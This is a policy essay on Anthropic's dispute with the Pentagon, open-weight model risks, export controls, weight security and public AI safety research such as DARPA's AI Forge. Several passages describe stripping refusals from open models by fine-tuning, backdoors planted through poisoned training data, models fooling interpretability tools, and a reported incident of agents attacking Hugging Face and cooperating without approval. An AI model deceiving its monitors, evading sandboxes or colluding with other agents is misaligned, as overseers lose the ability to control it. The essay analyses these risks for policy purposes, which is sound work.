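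Anthropic lost a separate case in Washington over a label the Pentagon had applied under a broader law. The appeals court had already refused to suspend the label while the United States was at war with Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed one company's financial loss against the danger of judges managing the military's technology in wartime. On 25 September, the court upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk whatever its motives. It reasoned that Anthropic trains its restrictions into each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about sabotage and deception, whereas Anthropic had enforced its limits openly. She warned that any replacement supplier would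 now have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

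On autonomous weapons, the two sides may be closer than the lawsuits suggest. The military has said that humans made the final decisions when it used AI in the war with Iran, and Trump and Xi agreed in November to keep humans involved in military decisions. The argument is largely about who sets the limit. A contract that allows any lawful use restricts the military only as much as the law does, so Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Those limits would bind every supplier and wouldn't depend on one chief executive's views.

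Neither of Anthropic's limits is mainly about extinction, but the Pentagon's fear is directly relevant to loss of control. A commander will see a company's power to stop a system that soldiers rely on as a weakness, while someone who expects AI systems to escape control will see an outsider's power to stop them as a protection, though perhaps not one to leave to a private company. The same difference explains how one government could treat Claude's restrictions as a threat in March and a gap in Fable 5's safeguards as a threat in June. For national security, it makes sense to put safeguards on everyone else while the state's own forces use a model freely.

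If the September ruling stands, its effect on safety will depend on which safeguards conflict with what the Pentagon wants. The military has not asked for models that can copy themselves to other computers, so training that prevents this would not conflict. But training a model to wait for human approval before it selects a target might remove something the military has asked for, and under the majority's reasoning a developer could not defend that training by citing good motives.

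## Should model weights be published or locked away?

The Pentagon had to argue with Anthropic about Claude's restrictions because Anthropic keeps the model's weights on its own computers. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without permission, including armies, companies and criminals. Publication also lets outsiders study the model and stops a few companies from controlling all access to it. Both camps are divided over whether these benefits outweigh the loss of control.

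### Why nobody can take a published model back

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable hard drive. Once people have downloaded the file, neither the developer nor a government can find and delete every copy. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability a month after release can warn people about it but can't withdraw the model.

Anyone with their own copy of a model controls its safeguards and can leave out the classifier that screens customers' requests. The model may still refuse dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can get around this with fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. They train the model on examples that comply with such requests until it stops refusing. This takes far less compute than the original training because the model already has the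 knowledge. A developer can make misuse harder by leaving some material, such as virology papers, out of the training data, though a skilled user could try to train the model on that material later.

A safety test of an open-weight model should therefore include attempts to remove its safeguards. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four approaches to evaluation that account for the special risks of open weights. The paper reviews 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. The standards didn't exist when the models were released, but the result still suggests that most developers learn about the risks only after publishing the weights.

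*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Hardware is an obvious candidate. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a one-terabyte model takes at least 13 of them. Few criminals own that many, and a company that rents out chips could ask customers how they plan to use them. But developers also publish much smaller models, and users can compress large ones, so hardware is a weak barrier to running models below the frontier.

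### Two ways to protect a national lead

If an American company published the weights of its best model, the Chinese armed forces could start using it the same day. The United States would keep its advantage in chips but lose its advantage in models. Officials who think this way want to keep frontier weights from adversaries, and they usually see publication as helping China.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American developers to publish their models, out of a different worry, that the rest of the world will come to depend on Chinese ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, note that Washington sees "geostrategic value" in advanced open-weight models. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and many can't afford expensive closed ones. Just Security expects them to adapt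 whatever open models they can get, so restrictions on American models would push them towards Chinese ones. In an industry letter, Microsoft (2026) and other companies argue similarly that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem that reaches every sector rather than on one frontier model.

Both groups want American power to grow, and a compromise could satisfy them for a while. American companies could publish models no better than the open ones China already has and keep their best models closed. China would gain little, and foreign users would have an American alternative.

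The compromise becomes harder to maintain as Chinese open models improve. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then published its weights. The model approached the performance of the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). An American company would have to publish a model nearly as capable as its best to compete, and the officials who worry about arming adversaries would object.

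Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also objects to open-weight models, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier development. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. Some evidence supports Ball. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Kimi K3 undermined investors' confidence in the American lead and raised questions about billions of dollars of data-centre spending. But if he is right, people worried about extinction might welcome this effect, since they want frontier companies to slow down.

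### Irreversible spread or concentrated power

Someone worried about extinction has a strong reason to oppose publishing model weights, because it can't be undone. If a closed model turns out to be able to help design a pandemic virus, or to pursue goals its developer didn't intend, the developer can switch it off. After publication, safety depends on everyone who has a copy, and a single careless user may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

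Others with the same fear support publishing weights. Independent researchers can examine an open model's internal workings without the developer's permission, so they may find problems the developer missed or hid. Publication also makes it harder for one company or government to keep powerful AI to itself, one of the dangers Cass-Beggs and da Mota warned about.

The attack on Hugging Face supports the case for openness. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* reports that the closed models the company tried blocked its investigation, and that it then ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* identifies that model as GLM 5.2. An open model helped the victim of an incident in which developers had lost control of their agents. But a closed model could have done the same job if its developer had a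 quick way to loosen restrictions for vetted defenders, so the incident also supports better access rules.

Openness probably helps defenders less in biology than in software, because a company can patch millions of computers in a day but nobody can vaccinate the world that fast. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, rejects a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he expects that sufficiently capable models could quickly turn viruses into weapons, while defences against them would take years to build even in the best case.

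The benefits of openness also have limits. Much safety research works well on older or weaker models, so researchers don't need every new frontier model to be public. Publishing models doesn't guarantee that power stays dispersed either, because only a few organisations have the compute to run many copies of a large model or train its successor. And a custom of publishing models wouldn't prevent Amodei's worst case, which, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models*, is a model that an authoritarian state trains in secret and gives directly to its armed forces.

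Most people on both sides of this argument could agree to publish weak models and keep back any that could help someone kill millions of people. Applying this rule requires testing models before release. Amodei wants compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Tech Policy Press also opposes banning open models but thinks the duty to reduce risk should be the same for open and closed models.

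American policy currently does the reverse. In August 2026 the White House told companies that Chinese open-weight models would fall outside its voluntary testing framework. Testing an open model can prevent the harm only if it happens before release. The US government can't make Moonshot submit a model by then, but it could still test the published version and warn defenders about what the model can do.

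### What the Diffusion Rule controlled

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American export rule to cover model weights. Its chip limits affected far more companies, but its treatment of weights shows how hard it is to control closed models when open ones are also available.

The control covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), exporters needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. BIS would normally approve exports to 18 friendly countries and refuse them elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States or those countries could store weights without a licence at sites that met security conditions, almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology,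 including later fine-tuned versions.

*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out two exemptions from BIS's licence requirement. Published weights needed no licence, and neither did any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had passed the threshold.

In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. It also said that the same models could bring large benefits if approved companies held them under secure conditions. This is a good argument for licensing closed weights, but anyone can download published weights, including people BIS would never have approved.

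The exemptions make more sense as a way to protect a national advantage. Requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download achieves nothing, and an adversary gains little from a closed model that is worse than a free one. But this reasoning doesn't justify letting a company publish the weights of a new, more powerful model without asking permission. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and American export rules have long exempted published technology.

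The table applies the rule to an American company whose closed model is above the threshold and more powerful than any open model, and to a Chinese company with a similar model.

| What happens | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| The American company stores the weights in its own data centre in India | No licence, if the site meets the security conditions |
| It sends the weights to an Indian company | It needs a licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
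| A Chinese company trains a closed model on American chips and sends the weights abroad | It needs a licence on paper, though BIS could hardly enforce this |
| The American company publishes the weights | No licence |
| A Chinese company distills the model by asking it millions of questions | No licence, because no weights cross a border |
| A spy copies the weights from a computer in California | The rule offers no protection, since its security conditions cover sites abroad |

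A company that couldn't get a licence to sell its model to an Indian bank could therefore have published the model for anyone to use. The loophole mattered less in practice because companies that earn money from closed models had little reason to use it, but nothing would have stopped a developer that wanted to publish for other reasons.

The second exemption let Chinese developers weaken the control. Each time one of them published a stronger model, the rule stopped covering every closed American model below that level. This is reasonable if the goal is to protect a lead, because those closed models no longer provide one. It is much less reassuring to someone worried about extinction, because the threshold depends on what people can already download, not on how dangerous a model is. If someone published a model able to design a pandemic virus, the rule would stop covering closed models up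 to that level too.

The rule also wouldn't have covered DeepSeek-R1 even if DeepSeek had kept its weights private, because the model came near the frontier with about 1/25 of the threshold compute.

The Diffusion Rule never had any effect on weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Most of the opposition concerned chips. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the rule had signaled to 120 countries that they couldn't count on the United States for the AI they wanted. The remote-access rule, which formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, covers chips but not weights. By then the US government had already restricted two models with a letter,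 a much blunter tool than the Diffusion Rule.

### How long does it take for a capability to become public?

A closed model's access rules protect people only until someone publishes a model with the same ability. Özcan and colleagues estimate that the best open models perform about 15% below closed ones. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* cites a 2026 Stanford report that found a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, and many of the Chinese models are open. These percentages depend heavily on the choice of test, and they are little guide to how long the gap would take to close.

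Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models trail the frontier by a few months on cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports that Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading Western models on cybersecurity tests. Both findings can be true if frontier models improve a lot in a few months.

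Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and open models are six months behind. Its developer can restrict access, but the ability becomes public in July anyway. If defenders need two months to repair the software it could attack, the restriction gives them enough time, at least where people install the repairs. If defence takes three years, as it might for a new kind of biological weapon, the world is exposed for two and a half years. Access restrictions therefore help much more when combined with measures that lengthen the lag or stop the next developer from publishing its weights.

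### Would limits on distillation help?

Distillation, which is common and legitimate within the AI industry, is one reason the lag is short. A White House memorandum calls the industrial-scale distillation that Chinese laboratories often use "adversarial", according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day.

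*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the US government had put none of the companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, and had issued no general policy on distillation. Anthropic, acting on its own, had stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which some had done to extract the model's reasoning, and had strengthened the separation between its older and newer models.

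Measures like these clearly help preserve a national lead, because they make a rival do its own research with its own chips. They could also reduce the risk of extinction by delaying when dangerous abilities appear in open models. They may do this better than chip controls, because they act directly on the process that copies abilities from closed models into open ones. A copied model may also lack the original's safeguards. But like chip controls, a limit on distillation doesn't restrain the leading developer, and the delay helps only if someone uses the extra months.

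Some countermeasures also make outside research harder. Safety researchers edit conversations to see how a model behaves in unusual situations and study its written reasoning for signs of deception. A company that blocks both to hinder Moonshot may also shut out researchers, unless it gives them separate access.

### Would a ban on Chinese models help?

The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* traces the idea of a ban to 2025, when the Commerce Department drafted rules but advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked them. Kimi K3 revived the idea, and officials discussed sanctions, the trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reports that the administration backed off for the time being after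 an outcry from the technology industry. Washington has since relied more on bans in government purchasing and on support for American alternatives, according to Zhou.

A ban could have some value for national security. A Chinese model might contain hidden flaws that a foreign agency could exploit, and companies that depend on Chinese models give Beijing some influence over them. But a ban would also protect American developers from cheaper competition. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thinks the dispute is mostly about money and market power.

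Banning American companies from using Chinese models would do almost nothing to reduce existential risk, because the weights would stay on the internet and anyone who already had a copy could keep it. As Amodei points out, people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The Atlantic Council asks how the government would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or one on a company's own servers. Ball warns that if the rules scare off the big cloud companies, start-ups will turn to "sketchier providers". Those providers are less likely to notice or report misuse.

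Licensing exports of American open models would be no easier. Just Security argues that developers would have to check who their users are, which would end open access, and that Americans could still misuse the models at home.

Beijing may make the most important decision about the spread of Chinese models. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. If it stopped its companies from publishing their best work, dangerous abilities would probably take longer to become public. China would be acting for its own advantage, though an American official and someone worried about terrorist misuse might both welcome the result. But Chinese models would be harder for outsiders to examine, and the strongest would be available mainly to Chinese companies and the state.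 That situation is closer to the danger that worries Amodei most.

### Protection against theft

A stolen model is like a published one in the most important respects, because its developer can't recall it and the thief can remove its safeguards. A theft would also shrink the American lead and add another group with a dangerous model, one that had already shown it would ignore the rules. Better security at AI companies therefore serves both goals more directly than the other measures here.

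RAND has examined dozens of ways to steal weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
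| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Level 3 would prevent many thefts that could put a model in the hands of criminals or terrorists. It wouldn't keep out Chinese intelligence services, so an official protecting a lead over China needs at least level 4, and probably level 5 for the most valuable models. Someone worried about extinction has good reason to want the same protection, because a government that steals a model may race ahead with it and may guard its own copy badly.

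The two framings also lead to the same policy on most other details. Under both, a security rule applies to the country's own developers, depends on what a model can do, and remains useful as long as the model is dangerous. Barriers against spies, such as Anthropic's isolated clusters, also help to stop the model from escaping.

One such barrier is a cap on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take almost 12 days. At ten kilobytes per second it would take more than three years, giving guards much longer to notice. A busy service needs more capacity than that to answer its customers, so its developer would also have to check what data leaves. Fully isolated machines would be safer but less convenient for research.

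Good security slows a company's work, and the highest level of security would probably require help from intelligence agencies. Both camps may accept the slower pace, but the agencies' involvement is more controversial because it would give the state a larger role inside the laboratories and perhaps easier access to their models.

Even if the weights are locked away, a rival can still distill the model, hire the researchers who built it or steal ideas that fit in a short document. Ord's study of the atomic bomb suggests that such ideas would leak even from a very secure project. Security also doesn't prevent the company that owns the model from using it recklessly.

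### What secrecy costs

Anyone with access to the weights could leak them, so security teams want to limit access to a few people. But safety improves when more people examine the model. Outside evaluators are easy to exclude on security grounds, and foreign ones are the easiest, as the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. A company could also use security as an excuse to keep out evaluators who might embarrass it.

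Controls on information can increase the danger they are meant to reduce. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that American rules against the spread of biological weapons may be making an attack more likely. A strict rule on weights could do similar damage if it stopped foreign experts from testing a model for dangerous abilities.

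However, evaluators can work inside the company on its own machines, as Amodei has proposed, and run tests that need full access to the weights without being able to copy anything out. The government could make this access a condition of the security rule, vet the evaluators, and let them publish their findings after removing details that would help an attacker. This would slightly raise the risk of theft but make it much more likely that someone notices a serious flaw.

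Secrecy also makes it harder to calm a rival's fears. Every government can see what a published model can do, but not what a heavily guarded one can do, so Chinese officials might assume that the United States is preparing a decisive advantage. They could then speed up their own programme or, under the logic of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, try to sabotage the American one.

A government can reduce this problem by disclosing more. It has to guard the weights and the systems around them, but it can still announce that the model exists and publish its test results and the compute used to train it. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that sharing information about capabilities usually makes a race safer. An official who wants to surprise an adversary will resist even these disclosures, while someone worried about extinction would want as much disclosure as security allows.

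Beijing may not believe test results it can't check, so it might ask to send its own inspectors. They would need some access to the machines that run the model, and level 5 security exists mainly to keep Chinese intelligence services away from those machines.

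## Does safety research funding buy the same research under both framings?

Security measures can keep unauthorized people from getting a model, but making the model safer to run takes research. Public funding for AI safety research looks like the easiest measure for the two camps to agree on. An army needs systems that do what they are told, and people worried about extinction need the same from far more powerful systems. Funding this research doesn't require either camp to give up chip sales or part of a lead in AI.

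The White House (2025) made the military version of this argument in its AI Action Plan. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, so its behaviour is hard to predict and the model is hard to use where lives are at stake. Research breakthroughs would make the United States "better able to use AI systems to their fullest potential" in national security. The plan calls for research in three areas. *Interpretability* research tries to find out what happens inside a model and why it behaves as it does. *Control* means getting an AI system to reliably do what people intend. *Adversarial robustness* is a system's ability to keep working properly under attack.

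The White House wants this research so that the armed forces can use AI more. People worried about extinction would also use it to find out which systems nobody should build yet.

### AI Forge

The plan gave the job to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. Its programme, AI Forge, also involves the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Commerce Department's testing centre. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university researchers, sets out 15 challenges, five in each area. DARPA chose them after a workshop with eight frontier companies and the AI chiefs of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. It looked for problems that companies neglect because solving them brings no quick profit.

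DARPA expects to fund several projects a year, according to its *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from American universities. Each project would last up to a year and cost $750,000 to $3 million, or sometimes more. Nearly 130 universities replied, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* web page. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, so the evidence so far is about what DARPA wants to fund.

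People worried about extinction could have written much of the guide. It discusses agents whose goals differ from their operators' and agents that notice they are being tested. The request for information also appeared on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who share that worry, under the title *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.

### Robustness and interpretability

An enemy can plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that appears only in certain situations, by slipping a few manipulated files into a model's training data. DARPA doubts that anyone can check all of a large model's training data, so it wants training methods that limit the damage. It also wants defences against AI attackers that can launch thousands of probes per second. These defences would stop an enemy from turning American systems against their users. They would also make it harder for a criminal to get round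 a model's safeguards, or for an insider to keep secret control of a model that millions of people rely on.

The two goals conflict over continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data after its release. DARPA has already decided that the military benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make continual learning secure. Someone worried about loss of control would want to see that research before deciding whether the benefits outweigh the risks, because a model that keeps learning may change after its safety tests.

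In interpretability, DARPA wants tools that let operators predict how a model will behave under stress and find the cause when it fails. Safety researchers could use the same tools to look for a model that is hiding its goals, but the two uses require different kinds of accuracy. A tool that correctly explains 99% of a model's decisions could greatly help a radar crew. It would be useless for detecting deception if the deceptive decisions were all in the other 1%, which is likely if the model has learned to fool the tool. DARPA recognizes part of this problem and warns that automatic explanations may be fluent but false.

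One challenge is to find ways to trace failures without looking inside the model. Such methods suit a military that depends on commercial models and may never see their weights. An AI company's safety team has the weights and would learn more by studying them.

### Tests for misuse and for rare failures

Both camps have reason to fund tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A defence agency may also learn from these tests what its own forces could do with the model. None of the AI Forge challenges involves such testing, which is done mainly by the government institutes.

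AI Forge does cover tests for loss of control. DARPA wants to check agents for deception and for goals that drift over time, and to estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures as well as average performance. Rare failures take many runs to find. If an agent fails disastrously once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

The acceptable failure rate differs greatly between the two framings. A commander might accept a drone that goes astray once in 10,000 flights, since pilots make mistakes too. The same rate would be intolerable for a system that runs millions of times a day and could do irreversible harm in a single run. A research programme could therefore meet all its military requirements without coming close to reassuring someone worried about extinction.

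### Systems more capable than people

One challenge set by the defence funder DARPA comes close to research on controlling AI that is smarter than its operators. The challenge is to work out how people can judge an AI scientist's results when the system knows more than any human expert. The guide mentions AI judges, ways to test whether those judges are reliable, and *scalable oversight*, which means methods that let people supervise work they couldn't fully check themselves. Many alignment researchers hope to use these methods on superintelligence.

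Another challenge concerns two ways training can go wrong: developers may reward the wrong thing, or a model may learn something that works in training but fails badly in a new situation. DARPA wants models that recognise when a situation is beyond their ability and ask a person for guidance. A third challenge is to build sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can do, on the assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy. OpenAI's sandboxing was inadequate in July 2026.

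DARPA's projects last one year, but it could take many years to develop a theory of whether oversight still works when a system is far more intelligent than its overseers. None of the 15 challenges is about deciding whether a system is too dangerous to build.

DARPA also wants systems to carry out their operators' intentions, whatever those are. That protects people from a disobedient machine, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota fear it could help a small group seize power, because a perfectly obedient machine, unlike a human soldier, can't refuse an illegal order. Research is therefore needed on when an AI system should refuse its commander, but the Pentagon is unlikely to fund it after its dispute with Anthropic.

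### Cooperation between agents and between states

When the Action Plan came out, Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed its research programme and hoped it would also cover interactions between AI systems, especially where industry neglects them. DARPA included these interactions, and wants groups of agents to keep working together when an enemy has taken over some of the members or is feeding them false messages.

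The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated too well, although no enemy had subverted them. Research that makes groups of agents harder to disrupt could also make a group like that harder to stop. Someone worried about loss of control would first fund ways to detect and break up unapproved cooperation. A military might also want these once it had seen its own agents cooperate without approval.

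AI Forge has no challenge on cooperation between states, such as how to verify a treaty or how two countries' AI systems could negotiate without starting a war. As part of the program, though, DARPA wants a signed record of everything that went into a system, so that a commander can ask exactly which software is running and what has changed. That record might incidentally help verify a treaty, since a foreign inspector checking a limit on training would ask the same questions.

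The table shows what would probably get little or no money if only one camp paid.

| Area | Neglected by a defence agency | Neglected by people worried about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Whether to allow continual learning at all | Defences against tricks on military sensors |
| Interpretability | Detecting a model that tries to fool the tool | Quick explanations for each type of operator |
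| Tests for misuse | Results that rival countries can use | Fraud, and hidden flaws in rivals' models |
| Systems more capable than people | Long-term theory; when to refuse an order | Military certification |
| Cooperation | Secret coordination between agents; treaties | Keeping a team of agents working under attack |

### Britain's institute after the change of name

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the United States soon followed. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025, so the institutes are a good test of whether work on loss of control continues under a national-security label.

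In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Some of its work changed, although Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that it "won't change". The institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. It gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, whose tasks include stopping people from using AI to make child sexual abuse images. It would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

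Every example of a risk in the announcement involved a human wrongdoer. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore these risks.

In July 2025 the institute announced the Alignment Project, which started with about £15 million for outside research on keeping advanced AI under control and offered grants of up to £1 million. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. British work on loss of control therefore seems to have grown after the institute changed its name, while work on bias moved to other programmes.

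Critics fear a different change, towards military use of AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the link with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by two AI Now researchers (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), argues that AI companies and safety organisations have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from engineering and weakened their meaning, which makes it easier to put unreliable systems into military use. It cites Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who thought that society, not its technical experts, should decide how much risk to accept, and who suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people.

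This warning is useful for AI Forge, because DARPA asks for evidence that certifying officials can trust but doesn't say how low the risk has to be. Khlaaf and Myers West consider existential risk speculative, but Starr's limit would be very demanding for anyone who takes that risk seriously, since a one in 10,000 annual chance of human extinction would reach it even with no other accidents.

### America's institute after the change of name

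In June 2025 the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to compare American AI with that of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, help American companies resist burdensome foreign rules, and work for American dominance of international standards.

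Loss of control isn't on the list. The statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems. In 2025 an official could have said loss of control was not yet a demonstrable risk. After the attack on Hugging Face, the same mandate could cover loss of control if the centre's managers wanted it to.

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the centre's director had been hired and fired within days in April, that his successor had resigned after a few months, and that the centre still had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had asked why. Since Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report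 that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. AP notes that some people hope this will bring the centre more money and attention, while others fear that the White House will soften its findings.

The budget is $10 million a year. Congress had allowed up to that amount in 2024, so the budget did not change with the new name. AP puts the $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which would be roughly $80 million.

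The two institutes used to publish some of their work together, including tests in late 2024 of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which covered biology, cyberattacks and the models' ability to help develop AI. Outsiders can no longer tell how much the American centre does on loss of control, since it publishes nothing. AI Forge's planned research on loss of control would bring new money, but through a defence agency, and it would not replace a public body that tests the latest models. The security label alone doesn't explain why Lutnick left loss of control off the American agenda, since Britain adopted a security label and kept it on.

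### Does safety research speed up AI?

A model that understands instructions and rarely makes mistakes is both safer and a better product. Training models on human ratings began partly as safety research, and it helped turn text predictors into chatbots that people would pay for. Safety research might therefore bring dangerous systems closer by making AI more profitable.

For a defence funder, this is an advantage. DARPA expects AI Forge to speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. Erwin Gianchandani, an assistant director of the NSF, said it would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". The Action Plan's call for safety research directly follows its call for research into new ways of making AI more capable.

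Someone worried about extinction has to weigh how much a project reduces the risk against how much sooner it makes dangerous AI arrive. Suppose researchers reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point for every month they have before dangerous AI arrives. A project that brings its arrival forward by a month then has to reduce the risk by more than one point to be worth funding. If it reduces the risk by only half a point, it increases the risk overall, although a defence agency might consider it a success because the army gets a useful system sooner.

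This objection applies to some research much more than to the rest. Better instruction-following makes a model easier to sell, so companies will pay for it anyway. A test for deception or a stronger sandbox adds little to what a model can do and may delay its release. Public money is therefore better spent on such tests and sandboxes, which also fit DARPA's rule of choosing problems without a quick commercial payoff.

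Faster military adoption is also a smaller worry than faster development of new models, though military contracts help pay for development. The objection gives the two camps a reason to rank the same proposals differently, but it doesn't show that safety research is harmful overall. The risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe would further reduce the benefit if safer systems made governments bolder.

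### Who gets the results, and who can do the work?

A method for detecting a deceptive model reduces the risk of extinction most if every frontier developer uses it, including Chinese ones. Keeping the research secret gives much less protection, because a loss of control could happen at a developer without access to it. DARPA's AI Forge is more open than one might expect of a defence programme. DARPA describes the work as fundamental research and wants participants to share their results, preferably under an open-source licence. But it guarantees sharing only within a forum of universities, companies and government bodies, and it also asks universities whether they could do classified work.

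Whether an official should object to sharing depends on the research. Defences against poisoned data would make Chinese weapons harder to sabotage, so there is a serious military argument for keeping them secret. A test that shows whether a model is trying to escape would help a rival's army very little, and would protect Americans if Chinese developers used it. Interpretability is harder to classify, because it could help developers find a model's hidden goal but could also help make a weapon reliable enough to use. When detailed results have to stay secret, as with tests for pathogens, governments could still share the method or the overall conclusion with an ally.

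DARPA also expects to restrict each project's leaders and key researchers to American citizens and permanent residents, and only American universities can apply. This is milder than the June directive on Anthropic's models, since visiting students might still be able to help, but it excludes many experienced people. The rule reduces the risk of espionage, which matters less for research that DARPA intends to publish anyway. Funders in other countries can hire some of the excluded researchers, as long as developers give them access to frontier models.

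### Is there enough money?

Public safety budgets are far smaller than what governments and companies spend on AI overall. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), 500 times the testing centre's annual budget. Anthropic's contract with Accenture averages $200 million a year, 20 times the centre's budget. If GPT-6 cost at least $25 billion to train, as Scott Alexander expected, the centre's annual budget would be at most 0.04% of that.

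| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| One AI Forge project | $0.75–3 million or more |
| American testing centre | $10 million a year |
| British institute | About $80 million a year |
| Accenture's work for Anthropic | $200 million a year |
| US pledge for AI in science | $5 billion |

These sums aren't directly comparable, because the $5 billion isn't an annual figure and will mostly help scientists use AI. Companies also do a great deal of safety research. Good safety research can be cheap, since a small team with access to a model that cost billions to create may find a serious flaw in it. But the budget limits how many people the government can hire and how many models they can test before release. The gap will probably widen if training costs keep rising and the budget stays at $10 million.

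AI Forge won't close it soon. Even ten projects at $3 million each would cost only $30 million a year.

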